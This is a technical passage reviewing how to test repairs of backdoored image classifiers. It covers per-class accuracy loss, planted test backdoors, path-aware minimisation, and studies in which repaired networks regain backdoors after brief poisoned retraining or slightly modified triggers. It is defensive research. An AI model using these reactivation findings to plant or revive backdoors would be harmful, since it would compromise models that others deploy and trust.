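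Their clearest example is the D3 repair of a CIFAR-100 network mentioned earlier, which left an ASR of 0.05 per cent. Over three runs, overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 points, but the worst class lost 24 to 26 points.

Overall accuracy hides such a loss because it averages over all the classes. If one of $C$ equally common classes loses $\delta$ points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by $\delta / C$. For 100 classes and a loss of 25 points, that is 0.25 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the network gets 25 more images wrong out of 10,000. In the D3 repair, overall accuracy still rose by 0.72 points, so the other 99 classes must have gained 72 + 25 = 97 points between them, or about 1 point each on average.

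The same study covers fine-pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the repair as a percentage, then the change in overall accuracy and the accuracy lost in the worst-affected class, both in percentage points. The warping attack bends the whole image slightly.

| Data and attack | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.2 / 0.0 / 1.6 | 5.1 / −1.2 / 15.5 |
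| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 3.7 / −0.6 / 16.0 | 5.7 / −1.9 / 52.0 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 0.0 / +0.9 / 10.7 | 3.4 / −0.3 / 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, warping | 6.0 / −1.1 / 15.7 | 2.3 / +2.2 / 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | 8.4 / +5.2 / 9.7 | 5.0 / +0.2 / 11.3 |

Against BadNets, fine-pruning hardly changed overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but the worst-affected class lost ten times as much accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced one class's accuracy by 52 points, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2.

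These ASRs are a best case because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each method, discarded those that left an ASR above 10 per cent, and kept the most accurate of the rest. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR and would have to choose settings by clean accuracy alone.

The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target. A likely reason is that some of the pruned neurons also helped the network recognise genuine members of that class. A sharp drop in one class could therefore be a clue to the target, but not a reliable one, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was not the worst-hit class in any run.

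Different repairs also damage different classes, so a defender who switches methods has to test every class again. When the researchers compared methods in pairs, a median of 22% of the classes badly damaged by at least one method were badly damaged by both.

Testing by class requires more data than testing overall. With 20 test images per class, a 25-point drop in accuracy is five more mistakes, and a few classes out of 100 will have two or three more mistakes by chance. The measured drop in the worst class usually overstates the true drop because it is partly due to chance, so it is worth testing that class again on new images before rejecting the repair.

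### Reconstructed and planted triggers

Neural Cleanse and similar methods can supply the triggers for step 2. Suppose a reconstructed trigger sent 99 per cent of images to one class before the repair but sends 2 per cent there afterwards, and the network now classifies most of the others correctly. The repair has then removed the shortcut that the method found, but the real trigger may use a different one, as it did in the Trojan experiment with Neural Cleanse. Searching the repaired network again may reveal a shortcut that the first search missed.

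Finding no suspicious pattern is weak evidence that a network is safe. Abad and colleagues backdoored networks and checked how often Neural Cleanse and two other detectors, Unicorn and BAN, identified them. The detectors found successful BadNets backdoors in several network designs but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18, the design researchers most often use to test such methods, than on the others.

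A defender who plants a backdoor in a second network has a trigger that certainly works. Wu and Wang suggested using a planted backdoor to choose pruning settings, and it can also be used to test the finished procedure. The second network should have the same design as the suspect one, and the defender should repair it with the same amount and kind of clean data. The defender should test several triggers, because most repairs in the earlier experiments removed some kinds of backdoor and left others. A reasonable set would include a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, and a clean-label attack.

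The defender should plant these backdoors only in copies of the network. In Huang and colleagues' language-model experiments, planting a second backdoor often erased the first, so planting one might weaken the unknown backdoor in the copy. The planted backdoor's ASR after repair measures how well the repair method removes that backdoor, and the defender still has to apply the method to the original network.

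A low measured ASR is stronger evidence when more triggered inputs are tested. If the true ASR were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With only 30 trials it would be 74 per cent. Zero successes in 300 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the true ASR is below 1 per cent, but 30 trials are too few to provide much evidence.

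### Retraining on a few poisoned examples

A repaired network can pass all these tests and still relearn the backdoor much faster than an ordinary network would learn it. Min, Qin and colleagues measured this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), using networks with four kinds of backdoor. They repaired each network, then retrained it for five epochs on a small set of images that included a few poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the attack.

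They compared the results with two controls, a network that had never had a backdoor and a backdoored network repaired by what they call exact purification. In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. This isn't possible in practice, but it indicates how well a repair could work.

The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after the retraining, averaged over the four attacks. The networks were ResNet-18s, and the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the original training data.

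| Network | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before the retraining, every network in the table looked safe. Afterwards, all four practical repairs had largely failed, while the two controls had changed little. Clean accuracy hardly moved, so an owner who monitored only that would not have noticed the failures.

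The controls are essential because any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Min and colleagues kept the number small because as few as ten BadNets examples significantly raised the ASR of a network without a backdoor. Even a single example of a blended trigger raised that network's ASR from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent. The difference in ASR between the repaired network and the control is therefore the evidence of a leftover backdoor.

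The result was common but not universal. When the attacker had poisoned only 1 per cent of the original data, the ASR of a blended backdoor stayed at 0.8 per cent after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and retraining. In a ResNet-50 repaired with FT-SAM, the ASR of a clean-label backdoor rose only from 4 to 18 per cent. The tests did not include fine-pruning.

This danger requires somebody to supply poisoned examples, unlike the earlier cases in which clean fine-tuning restored a backdoor. That could happen when a customer adapts a repaired network to a new task with data from an open source. A defender who controls all later training faces less risk, but may still want to know how easily the backdoor would come back.

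### Too close to the backdoored weights

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,w_{\text{repaired}}$$

This gives the backdoored network at $t = 0$ and the repaired one at $t = 1$. Measuring ASR at points in between shows how far the repaired network can move back towards the old weights before the backdoor works again.

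For the ordinary repairs, ASR had passed 20 per cent by the time the backdoored network's share of the mixture was somewhat more than half. For exact purification, ASR was still 2 per cent or less at that share, and it stayed low until the share passed about 80 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed high in all the mixtures, so a defender can't use it to tell how near a repaired network is to the point where the backdoor returns.

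Suppose, as an invented example, that a single weight of 1.0 turns the network's response to the trigger into a vote for the target class, and that the attack succeeds whenever this weight is above 0.4. One repair lowers the weight to 0.35 and another lowers it to −0.5, so both stop the attack. If training on a few poisoned examples then raises the weight by 0.2, it reaches 0.55 after the first repair, and the attack works again. After the second repair it reaches only −0.3, and the attack still fails.

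| | After repair | Halfway back to the backdoored weight | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | 0.35, attack fails | 0.675, attack succeeds | 0.55, attack succeeds |
| Second repair | −0.5, attack fails | 0.25, attack fails | −0.3, attack fails |

Both repairs have an ASR of zero, but the first stopped just below the threshold.

BTI, the method in the table that uses reconstructed triggers, trained the model on the right kind of example, but the backdoor still returned. Min and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions miss some of the features that the real trigger activates.

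### Path-aware minimisation

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, uses the same reconstructed triggers but computes each update from a point nearer to the backdoored network. Let $w_0$ be the backdoored weights and $w$ the current ones.

1. Reconstruct triggers with BTI, add them to clean images and keep the correct labels. Mix these with ordinary clean images.
2. Take a temporary step of length $\rho$ from the current weights towards the backdoored ones:

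$$\tilde w = w + \rho\,\frac{w_0 - w}{\|w_0 - w\|_2}$$

3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde w$.
4. Return to $w$ and apply that gradient, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w)$$

5. Repeat with new batches.

In the one-weight example, a temporary step of 0.2 moves the weight from 0.35 to 0.55, where the attack succeeds. If the reconstructed trigger resembles the real one, the loss at 0.55 is high and the update pushes the weight further down. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at perturbed weights, but its perturbation is not aimed back towards the backdoored network.

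On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, path-aware minimisation left an average ASR of 2.2 per cent, which rose to only 4.6 per cent after retraining. Combining the reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM instead gave an average ASR of 96.5 per cent after retraining, so the direction of the temporary step seems to matter.

Varying $\rho$ supports the explanation. The figures below are for a blended trigger.

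| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Increasing the step from 0.3 to 0.5 barely changes the attack success rate (ASR) after the repair, but it cuts ASR after retraining by almost three-quarters. A defender who measured ASR only after the repair, as is usual, would have had no reason to prefer the larger step.

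The method lowers accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. ASR after retraining was also higher on Tiny ImageNet, at 7.5 per cent on average and 14 per cent for a trigger that differs from image to image. The paper's text gives an average ASR below 4.5 per cent on all three datasets, but its tables contradict this.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a $\rho$ of 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. Because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the researchers suggest raising $\rho$ as far as possible while keeping clean accuracy above a chosen minimum, such as 92 per cent. They report only overall accuracy, so how much accuracy individual classes lose is unknown.

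### Modified triggers and the backdoor existence coefficient

An attacker who can't retrain the repaired network may still be able to change the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested six repairs against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. After repair, the original trigger had an average ASR of 17 per cent. Slightly modifying the trigger raised this to 94 per cent for an attacker who could see the repaired weights, and 60 per cent for one who could only query the network.

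Leftover backdoors explain little of this effect on CIFAR-10. The same procedure succeeded 85 and 57 per cent of the time on networks that had never had a backdoor, because adversarial examples fool ordinary networks too. The evidence for leftover backdoors is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the procedure succeeded 71 and 41 per cent of the time on repaired networks but only 40 and 14 per cent of the time on networks without a backdoor.

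Min and colleagues found a similar weakness using a method designed not to fool networks that had never been backdoored. The method raised ASR on repaired CIFAR-10 networks by an average of 66 points, while ASR on never-backdoored networks stayed low. Modifications developed against one repair also worked on networks repaired in other ways, though less well, with an average ASR of 32 per cent.

Adding random noise to each input gave limited protection. For one network repaired with FT-SAM, the strongest noise that Zhu and colleagues tried cut clean accuracy to 70 per cent, but the modified trigger still worked 75 per cent of the time. They did not test a majority vote over predictions on many noisy copies of each input.

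They define the backdoor existence coefficient to directly measure what remains of a backdoor. It requires three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and one trained without a backdoor (C).

1. In each layer of A, find the neurons with a large trigger-activated change.
2. Run triggered inputs through all three networks and record the activations of those neurons.
3. For each layer $l$, compute how similar D's activations are to A's, and how similar C's are to A's. Call these similarities $S_{DA}^{(l)}$ and $S_{CA}^{(l)}$.
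4. Rescale so that C scores 0 and A scores 1, and average over the $N$ layers:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac1N \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{DA}^{(l)} - S_{CA}^{(l)}}{1 - S_{CA}^{(l)}}$$

The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs produce similar activations in each network. It equals 1 when a network is compared with itself. If the similarity in one layer is 0.3 between C and A and 0.8 between D and A, the layer's score is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.71. If the similarities in a second layer are 0.4 and 0.5, its score is 0.17, and the coefficient is the average of the two scores, 0.44.

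Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high after repairs that brought ASR close to zero. For most attacks, it also correlated strongly with the success of a modified trigger, but these correlations are rough because there were only six repairs to compare.

Feature shift tuning had one of the highest coefficients, although it reduced the average ASR to only 2.4 per cent. It resets the final layer, which cuts the link between the backdoor neurons and the target class but may leave the neurons themselves largely unchanged. The retraining experiment is consistent with this, as a few poisoned examples were enough to restore the link. However, FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient, and backdoors in the models it had treated returned almost as readily.

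Another weakness of centred kernel alignment is that it ignores the overall size of the activations. If a repair shrank all the selected neurons' activations in a layer by the same factor, the coefficient would stay at 1 even if the response had become too weak to matter. A high coefficient therefore shows that the pattern of activity remains, but doesn't show whether later layers still act on it.

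The calculation requires the real trigger and a network without a backdoor, so a defender can use it only on a backdoor planted for testing. It can help explain why a repair failed, but the retraining test shows more directly whether the backdoor is gone.

### How far rankings depend on the setup

A small change in network design can reverse the ranking of two methods, so a defender who chooses the one that did best in published comparisons still needs to do this testing. The table gives the average loss, in points, that Song and colleagues reported over the worst-hit fifth of CIFAR-100 classes. PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of ResNet-18.

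| Attack and method | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fine-pruning | 6.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| BadNets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 12.4 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| Warping, fine-pruning | 9.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Warping, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.3 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Input-aware, fine-pruning | 3.6 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Input-aware, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

Against BadNets, fine-pruning did less damage in all three designs. Against the other two attacks, the method that did less damage to ResNet-18 did more to PreActResNet-18. The damage also depended on which target class the attacker chose. When Adversarial Neuron Pruning was used against the input-aware attack on ResNet-18, the loss was 6.4 points with one target and 2.1 with another.

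Results also depend on the pruning threshold and the network. Wu and Wang pruned neurons with a mask value below 0.2, whereas Min and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the best result for each attack. The method could not remove the BadNets backdoor from DenseNet-161, another image classifier.

Abad and colleagues examined this problem on a larger scale, reviewing 183 papers and running more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, three datasets and four network designs. The successful runs took over 170 days of computing time. They kept every defence at the default settings in its published code, because a defender facing an unknown attack has little basis for changing them. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates some methods.

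Fine-pruning is the third most popular baseline in the reviewed papers, but the 16 defences tested did not include it or any other repair that prunes neurons. The experiments tested Neural Cleanse only as a detector. They therefore don't rank pruning methods, but they show how badly default settings can transfer.

Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a network so that its attention maps match those of a separately fine-tuned copy. On CIFAR-100, it kept clean accuracy at 62 to 65 per cent and left an attack success rate of 20 to 33 per cent, depending on the poisoning rate. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. More than 73 per cent of the defences in the review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on ImageNet, so many published methods may have similar undetected problems.

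A stable ASR can be misleading too. I-BAU, which fine-tunes a network against the disturbances most likely to fool it, had one of the most consistent ASRs across the three datasets. But its clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 1 to 2 per cent, and a network with such low accuracy rarely predicts the attacker's target either. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU cut average accuracy from about 80 to 40 per cent even when the network had no backdoor. Someone who repairs every downloaded network as a precaution should therefore test the repair on a network known to be clean.

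Results also vary between runs of the same setup. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. If a repair fails in one run out of five, three tests on planted backdoors would all succeed 51 per cent of the time, and ten would all succeed 11 per cent of the time. A defender should repeat the repair several times and look at the worst result as well as the average.

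Shared code removes some of these differences between studies. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in BackdoorBench, including fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, channel-Lipschitz pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. They report 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence across four network designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates, which is less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations.

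Two groups can still get different results from the same code. Min et al. and Zhu et al. both used BackdoorBench to apply I-BAU to CIFAR-10 networks with a blended trigger in 10 per cent of the training data. After the repair, Min et al. measured an attack success rate of 5 per cent, while Zhu et al. measured 27 per cent. They used slightly different network designs, and their triggers or clean data may also have differed.

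The benchmark's website also offers the backdoored networks for download. Their triggers are known, so a defender can use them for a first comparison of repair methods without having to plant backdoors. The final test should still use a copy of the defender's own network, since even switching between ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18 changed which pruning method did less damage.
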